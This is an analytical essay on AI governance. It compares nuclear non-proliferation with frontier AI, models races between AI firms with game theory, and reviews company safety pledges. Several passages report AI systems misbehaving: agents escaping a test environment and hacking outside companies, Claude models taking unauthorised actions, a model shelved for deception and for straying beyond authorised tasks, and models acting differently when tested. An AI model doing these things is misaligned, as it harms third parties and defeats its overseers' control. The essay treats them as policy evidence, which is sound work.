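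Five countries had already tested a nuclear bomb by the time the Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature, 23 years after Hiroshima. Its enforcement is also weak. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, rates the IAEA's inspections highly but notes that any country can leave the treaty with 90 days' notice, as North Korea said it was doing in 2003. Punishment depends on the UN Security Council, where five nuclear powers each have a veto. The IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its obligations in June 2025, years after the violations. Israel attacked Iranian nuclear sites the next day, and the United States joined in later that month. Although the inspectors had done their job, governments still disagreed about how to respond to their findings.

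State control did not guarantee safety at home either. According to the encyclopedia entry *Atomic Energy Acts*, experts in 1946 did not see nuclear technology as a threat to public safety, and the law's few safeguards came mainly from fear that someone might divert material from government plants. After 1954 the Atomic Energy Commission had to both promote and regulate nuclear power. This conflict of interest lasted until 1974, when Congress dissolved the Commission and divided its functions between regulatory and research bodies, as EBSCO's *Atomic Energy Commission Is Established* recounts.

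The Commission's weapons programme had a similar conflict. Its tests in Nevada spread radioactive dust over nearby towns while officials told residents they were in no danger. In 1990 Congress apologised and set up a compensation fund. The case is relevant to concerns that AI companies will capture their regulators, because a government that runs a dangerous technology itself can have the same motive as those companies to play down the risks, and it can classify the evidence.

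People often cite the case of A. Q. Khan as an argument against giving companies access to dangerous technology. In the early 1970s Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, worked for a Dutch subcontractor of Urenco, a consortium that enriched uranium for power stations. He took centrifuge designs and lists of suppliers home to Pakistan, which used them to build a bomb. His network later bought parts from private workshops in Europe and Asia and sold enrichment technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. It operated for years before American and British intelligence agencies helped to expose it in 2003.

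Commercial enrichment spread the knowledge, and suppliers who wanted sales asked too few questions. But the British, Dutch and West German governments had set up Urenco by treaty, and the British and Dutch states owned much of it. Pakistan's government paid for Khan's work. Khan's network shows that once a technology has civilian customers and a long supply chain, a government's formal control over it can be much weaker than it looks. AI has far more customers, and spreading it would not require shipping equipment like centrifuges.

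### Nuclear technology and AI compared

The table lists seven differences between nuclear weapons and the most advanced AI. The last column shows whether each difference comes mainly from private leadership or from the technology itself, in which case it would remain if a government took over every AI company.

| Feature | Nuclear weapons | Frontier AI | Main reason for the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
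| Owner | States, with firms as contractors | Companies, with states as customers and regulators | Private leadership |
| Motive | Security and prestige | Profit and prestige, with growing military interest | Private leadership, though civilian demand creates the profit |
| Number of actors | One state in 1945, five by 1964, nine now | A handful of leading firms, mostly in the United States and China, and many followers | Both |
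| Physical bottleneck | Enriched uranium or plutonium | Advanced chips for training, but almost nothing for copying a finished model | Technology |
| Verifiability | Inspectors can measure material and detect traces of it | Large data centres are visible, but a model's abilities are not | Technology |
| Civilian value | Large in electricity and medicine, small elsewhere | Large in almost every industry | Technology |
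| Speed of change | Years between major designs | Months between major models | Technology, with competition adding to the pace |

More of the differences in the table come from the technology itself than from private leadership. Similarly, Hatz's review identifies five main differences that researchers raise between AI and nuclear technology, and only one is the role of private industry. The others are the intangible nature of AI software, AI's speed, the difficulty of monitoring it, and the lack of any event like Hiroshima to create agreement about the danger.

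*The Tragedy of Productivity* (Dasdan, 2026) compares AI with nuclear, chemical and biological weapons on eight features, including strategic value, substitutes and barriers to entry. It concludes that AI is harder to coordinate on most of them, though ownership is not one of the eight. The ratings are one author's judgment, but they show that someone can reach the six-premise argument's conclusion almost without its premise about who leads. Dasdan argues that the most important barrier to coordination is that military and economic AI are inseparable, so limits on one would also be damaging limits on the other.

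Past cases suggest that private ownership does not rule out control where inspectors have something physical to check. Private utilities own nuclear power plants in several countries, and the IAEA inspects many of them. The governments agree to the inspections and require the companies by law to allow them. Inspectors under the Chemical Weapons Convention also visit privately owned factories.

The Soviet Union, by contrast, signed the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons and then secretly expanded its programme, even though the state owned all of it and could have ended it with an order. The treaty had no inspection system, and a vaccine laboratory can look much like a weapons laboratory. State ownership also made cheating easier to organise and hide. These cases differ in too many other ways to settle the matter, but they suggest that being able to check compliance matters more than who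 owns the technology.

Private leadership in AI still matters because it adds parties whose consent or obedience a government needs, and gives them a commercial reason to continue when their government would rather stop. Companies lead partly because of the technology itself. Customers will pay for AI and anyone with enough money can buy chips, whereas no investor would have paid for the Manhattan Project. A government that took over AI would therefore have to suppress or absorb a huge civilian industry, which the American government did not have to do with nuclear technology in 1946.

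### What researchers make of the analogy

Recent writers agree on most of these differences but disagree about how much of the nuclear model still applies to AI. Horowitz and Kahn (2025) reject the model in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*. They describe non-proliferation as an export cartel, which works only when its members control an input that outsiders cannot get elsewhere, and they argue that AI has no such input. Chips come closest, because one Taiwanese company makes most of the advanced ones using machines from a single Dutch supplier. But smugglers have moved large numbers of restricted chips to China, Chinese firms may learn to make their own, and better algorithms reduce the number of chips a developer needs.

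Horowitz and Kahn add that even an old, crude bomb transforms a country's position, whereas the value of AI rises gradually with its performance. A non-proliferation treaty can therefore set its limit at possessing a bomb, but an AI agreement would have to choose a level of performance, and the relevant level keeps changing. They prefer bodies like those that set standards for aviation, medicines and telecommunications.

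Supporters of chip controls think this gives up too early. Among the works that Hatz reviews, Mauricio Baker argues that verifying an AI treaty could become about as manageable as verifying a nuclear one, provided that governments focus on hardware and develop the methods in advance. Vermeer (2024) argues in *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* that a nuclear-style system may suit AI that poses serious risks, needs substantial resources and depends on physical assets that governments can monitor. Training the largest models meets these conditions today, but running a copy of a finished model mostly does not.

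*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds close counterparts to nuclear safeguards, such as a chip register in place of uranium accounting and power monitoring in place of environmental sampling. It also notes that chips are not radioactive, so border guards cannot detect them as they can nuclear material, and that thieves can copy a model's weights (the numbers that encode what it has learned) without limit. Chip controls could therefore slow the building of new frontier models but would do little about existing ones. Makrehchi (2025), in *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution*, also accepts that AI's possible consequences resemble those of nuclear technology, but thinks AI spreads too fast for traditional treaties.

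Counting chips would not reveal what a model can do, and Rost argues that proposals for an "IAEA for AI" fail on this point. An inspector can weigh plutonium without knowing how to design a bomb, but a person who tests an AI model may need to understand the task at least as well as the model does. Tests can show that a model has a dangerous ability but cannot prove that it lacks one, and some models behave differently when they detect a test. These problems arise whether the developer is a company or an army, though a company can also invoke trade secrecy.

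Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, contributors to *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), add a reason why governments might refuse even effective inspections. States let the IAEA into their nuclear plants partly because a power station reveals little about their armed forces. An inspector with access to a leading AI model could learn about military plans, industrial secrets and weaknesses that an enemy might exploit. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists similarly stresses that a country can run a power reactor without making bomb-grade uranium or separating plutonium, so the United States can supply fuel to dozens of partners on condition that they do neither. Dasdan thinks civil and military nuclear work are harder to separate. The long dispute over Iran's enrichment plants supports that view, but AI has no comparable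 line between civil and military work at all.

Vaynman and Volpe nonetheless draw on non-proliferation to propose a cartel of leading states and companies that would make military AI visibly different from civilian AI, for example by requiring separate hardware or digital watermarks. Companies might join to win government contracts and avoid exclusion from valuable markets. The cartel would give private firms a role in enforcement that they never had in nuclear treaties. However, Horowitz and Kahn's objection applies here too, because the threat of exclusion is weak if outsiders can get a nearly equivalent model for free.

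Fujimoto and Benz defend the nuclear analogy because nuclear history is the longest record of hostile superpowers learning to check on each other when the stakes were high, though they don't think existing arms control is ready for AI. Hatz agrees that the comparison can be useful even where the technologies differ, since policies that don't carry over to AI are also instructive. Bold proposals from 1946 also make it easier to discuss equally bold ones for AI.

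The order of events may be the most useful lesson for a contest between companies. Boudreaux and colleagues, whose work Hatz reviews, argue that the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only after each superpower could destroy the other and both saw a benefit in stopping the spread of the bomb. State ownership had been in place since 1945, but governments did not use it to exercise restraint jointly until more than two decades later, after what each side feared had changed.

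## How competition turns shared concern into a race

The leaders of AI companies warn that the technology could cause a catastrophe, yet they still race to improve it, much as the superpowers raced to build nuclear weapons despite recognising the danger. According to the argument's third premise, competition drives this behaviour because a firm that holds back alone loses ground to its rivals, who go on creating most of the danger.

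### A worked example

Suppose two firms share a market worth 100, and each can develop its next model carefully or fast. If they make the same choice, they split the market equally. If only one goes fast, it takes 80 and leaves 20 for its rival. Each firm that goes fast also adds a 10% chance of an accident that would cost each firm 100, perhaps because customers stop trusting AI. One fast firm lowers each firm's expected payoff by 10, and two lower it by 20.

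| | Firm B is careful | Firm B goes fast |
|---|---|---|
| Firm A is careful | 50 each | A gets 10, B gets 70 |
| Firm A goes fast | A gets 70, B gets 10 | 30 each |

Whatever B does, A gains 20 by going fast. It gets 70 instead of 50 if B is careful, and 30 instead of 10 if B is fast. B faces the same choice, so both go fast and get 30 each, although each would have got 50 if both had been careful. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and it arises even though both firms know the exact risk and take their own losses fully into account.

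A worse accident could change the result. Going fast wins a firm an extra 30 of the market but adds a 10% chance of the accident, so being careful becomes the better choice if the accident would cost each firm more than 300. But once a firm is bankrupt, further damage costs its owners nothing, because the law generally protects their other property. Askell and her co-authors note that this may lead companies to give too little weight to the worst accidents.

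Outsiders' losses have no such limit. If the accident would cost the rest of the world 5,000, each fast firm imposes an expected harm of 500 on other people to gain 20 for itself. The 500 isn't in the table, so it doesn't affect what the firms do.

A government could change the firms' choice with a penalty of more than 20 for going fast. The penalty can be far smaller than the harm it prevents, because it only has to exceed the firm's private gain. If the government catches only half the firms that break the rule, the penalty has to exceed 40.

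Customers and staff could also discourage firms from racing by leaving in protest. Suppose a firm that goes fast alone loses enough of them that its payoff falls from 70 to 45, which is less than the 50 it would get by being careful too. The firm would still do better by going fast if its rival did, so the prisoner's dilemma would become an assurance game, in which each firm does best by matching the other.

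Even then, each firm needs a lot of trust in the other. If a firm thinks its rival will be careful with probability *p*, being careful is worth 50*p* + 10(1 − *p*) and going fast is worth 45*p* + 30(1 − *p*), so being careful is better only if *p* is above 0.8. The result also depends on where the customers go. If the careful rival picked up more than 20 of the 25, being careful would be the best choice whatever the other firm did. This is roughly what people hope for when they talk about a race to the top.

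### The Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman model

The best-known formal model of an AI race comes from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), in which *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, which is equally likely to be any number from 0 to µ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins, so a team can make up for lower capability by taking fewer precautions. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster otherwise.

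A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is "enmity". At *e* = 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

In the simplest version, no team knows any team's capability, including its own. If one of the *n* teams slightly lowers its safety level *s*, its chance of winning rises by the size of the cut divided by µ, and winning instead of a rival is worth *s* × *e* to it, where *e* is the level of enmity. But the cut also makes its AI more dangerous in the 1/*n* of cases in which it would have won anyway. The two effects balance at *s* = µ/(*en*), and if that number is above 1, teams choose complete safety. Safety therefore falls with more teams or more enmity and rises with µ, because a larger µ makes skill matter more than risk-taking.

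The next table applies their formulas to µ = 2, where the largest possible difference in skill is twice the largest possible difference in precautions.

| Teams | Enmity | Chance of disaster if teams know no capabilities | If each knows only its own | If all know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

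Armstrong and his co-authors found, to their surprise, that knowing more about capabilities can lead teams to take more risks. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to gamble, and a leader that knows a rival is close has a reason to cut corners. Adding teams nearly always increases the danger, except when each team knows only its own capability and µ, the importance of capability relative to risk-taking in deciding who wins, is large. In that case only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many others.

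In this simplified model, teams choose once, the race has a finish line, and only the winner can cause a disaster. Real companies release new AI models every few months and can respond to what their rivals do. Askell and her co-authors point out that AI development may be a race to stay ahead, with no end. Repeated interaction generally makes cooperation easier, because a firm that cheats can expect its rivals to retaliate later.

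### Would firms stop if their rivals did?

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. "I think so," Hassabis replied. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said he would prefer that as well, but thought an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach.

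These answers are compatible with either game, because players in a prisoner's dilemma also prefer joint restraint to a joint race. The games differ in whether a firm would carry on if it were sure that its rivals had stopped, and neither man was asked that.

In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) use the exchange to introduce a model in which two firms profit from better technology but risk a disaster that would end both firms' profits. The risk depends only on the more advanced firm's technology. When the risk is low compared with the profits, each firm keeps developing its technology whatever the other does. When the risk is high, each wants to stop if and only if the other stops, which makes the situation an assurance game.

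A small change to the worked example shows why. Suppose the chance of an accident is 10% whether one firm goes fast or both do, and an accident would cost each firm 400. If its rival is careful, a firm now does better by being careful too, with a payoff of 50 instead of 40. But if the rival is already going fast, being careful doesn't make an accident any less likely, so the firm may as well go fast too and take its half of the market.

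*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) uses this logic to argue that when a disaster would hit everyone and firms lose a lot by coming second, they race however large the disaster would be. In the paper's worked example, that holds only for a firm that is certain its rival will race. A firm should be careful if it thinks the chance that its rival will be careful is above 300 divided by the loss from an accident. That threshold is 75% when the loss is 400, but only 10% when it is 3,000. A large enough danger can therefore restrain firms that trust each other even a little.

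Trust has a similar effect in *Racing to Ruin*. If each firm strongly suspects that the other will never stop, both race until disaster strikes. With moderate trust, they may stop at once or race to the end, and with high trust they almost certainly stop. It usually helps if firms can quickly see each other's decisions, though this can also tempt each firm to wait for the other to stop first.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) presents a second model, in which firms can slow down and speed up again while safety research advances at a steady rate. Racing is the only stable outcome when the risk is low, restraint is the only one when it is high, and either can be stable in between. Restraint is harder if firms can hide their progress until they release a product, because a firm that secretly speeds up can build a larger lead before the others react.

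Armstrong and his colleagues found that information is dangerous, but their older model concerns a different kind of information. In it, teams learn how strong their rivals are and then make a single choice. In the newer model, firms see what their rivals are doing and can respond, so openness lets them punish cheating and reward restraint. Real companies are closer to the second case, which suggests that being able to observe rivals would help on balance.

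*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide their resources between speed and safety while racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at a wide range of mental tasks. As more firms enter, each spends a larger share on speed. With enough firms, they keep racing even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. Dziuda explains in the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win. But Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn also find that if one firm can convincingly commit to moving cautiously, its rivals should slow down too.

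*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three companies during the period between AI that automates machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. In the model, racing companies get through this period in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule that limits research by all three, it takes 69 months and the chance falls to about 4%. When only one company adopts the slower pace, its rivals slow down only part of the way, and most of the benefit disappears.

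Gan's figures illustrate the mechanism and are not a forecast. The 18 months and the 75% come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan sets the strength of competition at the level that would make companies race that fast. The model therefore shows how strong competition would have to be to produce such a race, but it is not evidence that competition is that strong.

### Evidence that competition shortens safety work

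The most direct evidence is a Financial Times report from April 2025. According to the summary in *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025), eight people familiar with the matter said OpenAI had recently given staff and outside groups just days to evaluate its models. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in 'reckless' AI push* reports that testers had six months for GPT-4 in 2023 and that one current tester called the change "reckless". The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* reports that sources attributed the hurry to competition from Meta, Google and xAI.

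All three articles are based on the same report about one company. A shorter testing period also does not by itself mean worse testing, because automated tests can do in days what once took people weeks. But the testers, who were in a good position to know, complained that the work had become less thorough too.

OpenAI slowed some of its work in the summer of 2026 despite the pressure to compete. In July, it revealed that its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and hacked at least two companies, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the incident had forced the company to pause model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). In August, OpenAI also slowed the release of its Astra model because of its "critical" cyber capabilities, TechSpot reported. OpenAI had not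 said when it would resume its largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains models by trial and error, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold*.

A leading company slowed down without a promise that its rivals would do the same, but it did so after a serious security breach and just over a week after Senator Bernie Sanders had threatened Senate action against companies that failed to slow down. In terms of the worked example, the breach made an accident look more harmful and the threat made a penalty look more likely. Competition may have delayed restraint until something had gone wrong, but it did not make restraint impossible.

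Delaying a release also doesn't always slow development, because companies use new models for their own research before releasing them. Brinton calculated in *If it's not safe for the public* that the models available to most Anthropic employees between late February and late September 2026 were, on average, more capable than its public ones. The researchers Alan Chan and Sam Manning told Fortune that companies had often not put safeguards in place for internal use (Gioino, 2026, *'We can't trust them completely'*). If firms are racing mainly to use AI to build better AI, they have the most to gain from rushing internal use, which outsiders see little of.

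annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, proposes a remedy for this stage. A developer would file a digital fingerprint of each new version of a model with an auditor and could then use that version only for safety testing for a fixed time, starting at ten days and perhaps rising to 90. A fixed period would stop a company from shortening its tests because a rival was about to overtake it.

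### Evidence from outside the companies

Better data come from structural biology, where scientists compete to be the first to work out a protein's shape and a public database records the quality of each result. In *Race to the Bottom*, Hill and Stein (2025) found that more promising proteins attracted more competition, and that scientists worked out their shapes faster but less well. The pattern was weaker among scientists whose jobs depended less on publishing first, which supports the view that competition caused it. Hill and Stein estimate the cost of improving the poor results at between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion since 1971.

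This is good evidence that rivalry can lower quality even among people who care about their work. It is weaker evidence of how much AI companies cut back on safety, because a poor protein structure rarely harms anyone and the scientists could expect others to correct it.

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired volunteers in a game with an uncertain end. In each round, players chose either safe development, which moved them one step, or unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and gave a higher immediate payoff. Unsafe choices raised a player's own risk of a setback after winning or tying, to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group.

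The researchers expected players to be more careful when the maximum was 90% than when it was 60%, but found no significant difference. Players' general attitude to risk didn't predict their choices either. But players were more likely to choose unsafe development if their opponent had just done so. They also tended to take more risks when behind, although that result was weaker and depended on how the researchers analysed the data.

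The researchers looked for these patterns only after their original hypotheses had failed, so other studies need to confirm them. The setback also harmed only the player who took the risk, whereas an AI disaster would harm everyone. Still, players reacted to a rival's last move as one would expect in an assurance game, which suggests that restraint can spread as well as recklessness.

### The employees' letter

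On 28 July 2026, AI company employees published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". It warned that automated AI research might make AI advance faster than people could understand or control. It said each company and country was under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" this acceleration. The signers asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for deliberately pacing the acceleration, but they did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

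Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that more than 1,200 people, including senior executives, signed the letter within a day. Willison (2026) gives a later count of 1,324. The signatories included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, reproduced an early count of the open letter's signatories by employer in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*. About 9.8% of Anthropic's staff had signed, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's, based on staff numbers from LinkedIn. He noted that xAI was conspicuously missing. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that AI could wipe out humanity, thought the letter played down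 the danger.

The letter is strong evidence that many people inside the companies believe the third premise. Some of them decide how fast their companies go, so their belief matters even if it is mistaken. The letter is weaker evidence that the premise is true, because the companies gave up nothing when their staff signed, and a firm that wanted to keep racing would also find it convenient to blame its rivals. About 96% of the staff at the three companies had not signed by the early count, though many may not have heard of the letter or may have avoided public statements.

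Axios called the situation a classic prisoner's dilemma. If that is right, the tools the signers want would have to include both penalties and ways for firms to check on one another. The letter's wording allows both.

### Scoring the conditions for cooperation

The five conditions that Askell and her co-authors list correspond to the entries in a payoff table. Let *a* be a firm's payoff when both firms cooperate, *b* its payoff when it cooperates alone, *c* when it alone defects, and *d* when both defect. If *p* is the probability that the other firm cooperates, then cooperating is worthwhile when

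*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b* > *pc* + (1 − *p*)*d*.

Cooperation becomes more attractive as *p*, *a* and *b* rise and as *c* and *d* fall. The ratings below are rough judgements of how well the frontier firms met each condition in late 2026.

| Condition | Term | Rating | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| High trust | *p* is high | Poor | Firms cannot see one another's internal models |
| Large shared gains from cooperating | *a* is high | Good | Leaders of several firms say they would prefer a slower pace for all |
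| Little harm to a firm that cooperates alone | *b* is high | Poor, but better for short delays | Customers, staff and investors can move to a rival |
| Little benefit to a firm that defects alone | *c* is low | Poor | The leading firms are close together and AI speeds up their research |
| Large shared losses if nobody cooperates | *d* is low | Mixed | Firms fear a catastrophe but would pay only part of its cost |

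The rating for shared losses is the most debatable. A catastrophe that killed everyone would kill a company's managers too, so limited liability would not protect them. But firms disagree about how likely such a catastrophe is. Askell and her co-authors warn that this disagreement makes cooperation harder, because the less worried firms have more to gain from defecting and the cautious firms know it. Even one confident firm could keep the others racing.

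Trust is probably the easiest condition to improve. Askell and her co-authors expect it to reinforce itself, because a firm that is shown trust has more reason to return it. Distrust can build in the same way. Payoffs are harder to change, especially for a firm that cooperates alone. Axios reported that about 40% of the value of the American stock market was tied to AI, so investors could lose a lot if a company announces a long delay.

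### Is it worth so much to be first?

All of these models assume that firms gain by moving faster, but followers have advantages too. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) finds that competition can lead firms to release AI too early when being first is valuable, but can also make them wait too long because each wants to learn from its rivals' experiments.

Firms may also overestimate what they would lose by coming second. In structural biology the loss is moderate. Second-place projects are nearly 20% less likely to appear in a top journal and receive 21% fewer citations, according to Kellogg Insight (2025). iSchools reports that the 877 structural biologists Hill and Stein surveyed greatly overestimated both their chance of being beaten and how much they would lose if they were. If AI executives make the same mistake, better information would relieve some of the pressure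 to race without any agreement or law.

AI may differ from industries in which latecomers caught up, because a lead in AI could grow. In Gan's model, the most advanced AI speeds up research tenfold for the same computing power, so the first firm to build it could pull further ahead. Nobody yet knows how large this effect will be. As companies automate more of their AI research, they can rely less on the experience of those other industries.

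Competition can also reward safety. The Civitas Institute argues that it will if customers understand the risks of the products they choose, and that new disclosure laws and independent research are helping them understand. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models businesses that build products on another company's AI model. Competition generally leads these businesses to spend more on safety than would maximise their joint profit, because mistakes such as bad legal advice from a chatbot cost them money. But the AI model's supplier may spend too little, since it doesn't receive the full benefit. Tsoy excludes catastrophic risks, which matter most to the argument.

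Drug companies also profit from speed, but they do not generally race to sell untested medicines. Askell and her co-authors suggest that this is because regulators, courts and customers hold them responsible for more of the harm they cause. Competition is thus dangerous mainly when firms can leave other people to bear the harm from an accident. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes such conditions in AI, where many of the harms fall on third parties and a company that delays a release for more testing risks losing customers to a less cautious one.

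### Leaders with a large lead

A firm far ahead of its rivals can be careful without falling behind. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, the leading team's safety level is its lead over the second team divided by enmity when all capabilities are public. With enmity at 1, a lead of 0.2 gives a safety level of 0.2, and a lead of 1 or more gives complete safety. Similarly, the leader in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* may pause until either safety research or its rival catches up.

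The third premise is therefore too strong if it means that competition stops every firm from holding back. It applies best to a close race. But in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, the follower keeps racing while the leader pauses, so the leader can be careful only while its lead lasts. A leader may also misjudge its lead, because its rivals' best models are often still secret. And a firm that thinks it is more responsible than its rivals can cite the value of a large lead as a reason to race for one.

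## What firms have promised, and what they have kept

Companies would have less reason to race if each could count on the others to be careful. The leading AI developers have made many public promises about safety, some alone and some alongside governments. No law enforces these promises, so they are a fair test of whether companies can restrain themselves. Since 2023, several companies have weakened promises that were becoming expensive to keep. But in 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each delayed a major model, though no law required it.

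### Safety frameworks and their exceptions

A safety framework is a company's published plan for handling models that become dangerous. It lists the abilities that would worry the company, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon, and the safeguards the company will add before it trains or releases a model with those abilities. Anthropic published the first, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. OpenAI followed with a draft of its Preparedness Framework that December, and Google DeepMind published its own in May 2024.

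OpenAI's framework of April 2025 has two danger levels. A model is rated "High" if it could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and "Critical" if it could open up new ones. OpenAI promises adequate safeguards before it releases a High model, and also during development for a Critical one. But if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own requirements. It must first confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that it doesn't meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm, and its safeguards must remain stronger than the other developer's.

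There is a reasonable case for such a clause. If criminals can already get dangerous help from a rival's model, OpenAI prevents little harm by withholding the same help. The clause also matches how a sensible player behaves in an assurance game, being careful as long as others are. But OpenAI decides for itself whether it has met the conditions, and one careless developer can lower the standard for everyone else. Google DeepMind made a similar reservation in February 2025, writing that its use of its own protocols might depend on whether other companies adopted similar ones.

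Anthropic went further, pledging in its original policy to pause training if its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities. It has since revised that pledge twice.

| Version | What Anthropic promised | When the promise would not hold |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | To pause if its safeguards fell behind | An extreme emergency, with a reckless developer close to causing a global catastrophe |
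| October 2024 | The same, with new danger thresholds | A rival passes a threshold, or is about to, without equivalent safeguards |
| February 2026 | To delay as needed if it has a significant lead and cannot show that catastrophic risk is contained | The lead runs out |

By 2026, Anthropic's pledge, which had once applied in all but the worst emergencies, applied only when the company was comfortably ahead. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time magazine that Anthropic would not help anyone by stopping training while competitors continued. The new policy contains the same argument: if careful developers pause and others don't, the least careful set the pace. Anthropic replaced the pledge with a list of safety goals, a promise to publish risk reports every three to six months, and a separate list of measures that it thinks the whole industry should take but that it will not take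 alone.

This is strong evidence for the third premise, that competition stops a firm from holding back alone. Anthropic, whose founders left OpenAI partly over safety, decided that it could not keep an unconditional promise to stop, both because of competition and because it had found it hard to tell whether a model had crossed a threshold. A less charitable reading is that the company dropped the pledge just as it was likely to start costing money. Either way, a rival would have been wrong to rely on the 2023 version.

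### The race to the top

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, believes that competition can also improve safety through a "race to the top", in which one company's good practices push others to match them. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) gives recruitment as an example. Many people join Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. "Almost without fail", Amodei writes, those companies then become much more interested in the practice. Customers and journalists sometimes have the same effect, and rivals can copy safety techniques that Anthropic publishes.

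The spread of safety frameworks fits the theory. Anthropic had one in September 2023, its two closest rivals had one within eight months, and twelve companies had one by late 2025. Embedded evaluators, who are outside assessors with continuing, employee-like access to a company, spread even faster. Anthropic committed to them in September 2026, and OpenAI announced its own version in November.

Other explanations fit these dates too. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, had promoted safety frameworks to several developers, and governments asked for such frameworks at a summit in 2024. OpenAI invited evaluators in after its models had broken into other companies' systems, so it had its own reason to reassure people. The recruitment story also comes from a chief executive describing the merits of the company's own strategy. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*,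 likes the mechanism but suspects that some candidates praise a practice to fit in at Anthropic, and that this leads other companies to overestimate the practice's importance.

Companies can also match one another's weaknesses. Anthropic added its exception for careless rivals in October 2024, Google DeepMind published its reservation in February 2025, and OpenAI added its clause in April 2025. Nobody outside the companies can show that one copied another, either in these provisions or in the good practices.

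Mowshowitz mainly objects that Anthropic has to build leading models to have this influence, which draws its rivals into a race on capability as well as on safety. That is a bad tradeoff if even the best company's safety practices are inadequate, as Mowshowitz thinks they are. Amodei acknowledges that although a leading company can do more to raise other companies' standards, being ahead "also accelerates the field".

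The theory works best for practices that outsiders can see and that cost little, such as publishing a framework. A job candidate can read the framework but cannot see how well a company guards its model weights or how many warnings its managers ignored. The theory also gives little reason to expect a company to stop training a model, since staff and customers may admire that decision and still leave for a company with a better product.

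### Two companies hold back

OpenAI shelved a model called GPT-6.1 Astra that it had planned to release in October 2026, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). Saachi Jain, who leads safety at the company, said the model had fallen short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model does what its developers intend. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had more trouble staying within the tasks users had authorised.

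This was unilateral restraint, because no competitor had promised to do the same. OpenAI also acted on a test result, before the model had harmed anyone outside the company, whereas its training pause followed the hacking incident in July. The sacrifice was moderate, since OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. OpenAI also set the standard, ran the tests and decided what counted as a failure, so the episode shows that the standard can stop a release, but not whether it is high enough. On 29 September, a day after the news about GPT-6.1, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

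Anthropic paused the training of unreleased models for several weeks after reporting in late July that Claude models had taken unauthorised actions, according to Nolan's *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (2026). Axios reports in *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) that the company moved around 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and that each team had to meet set security criteria before returning to its previous work.

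On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had put off its next model's pretraining, the long and expensive first stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January. The delay did not follow an accident. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces a passage in which he explains that the company wanted better security for its model weights and better alignment before it trained anything stronger. He calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

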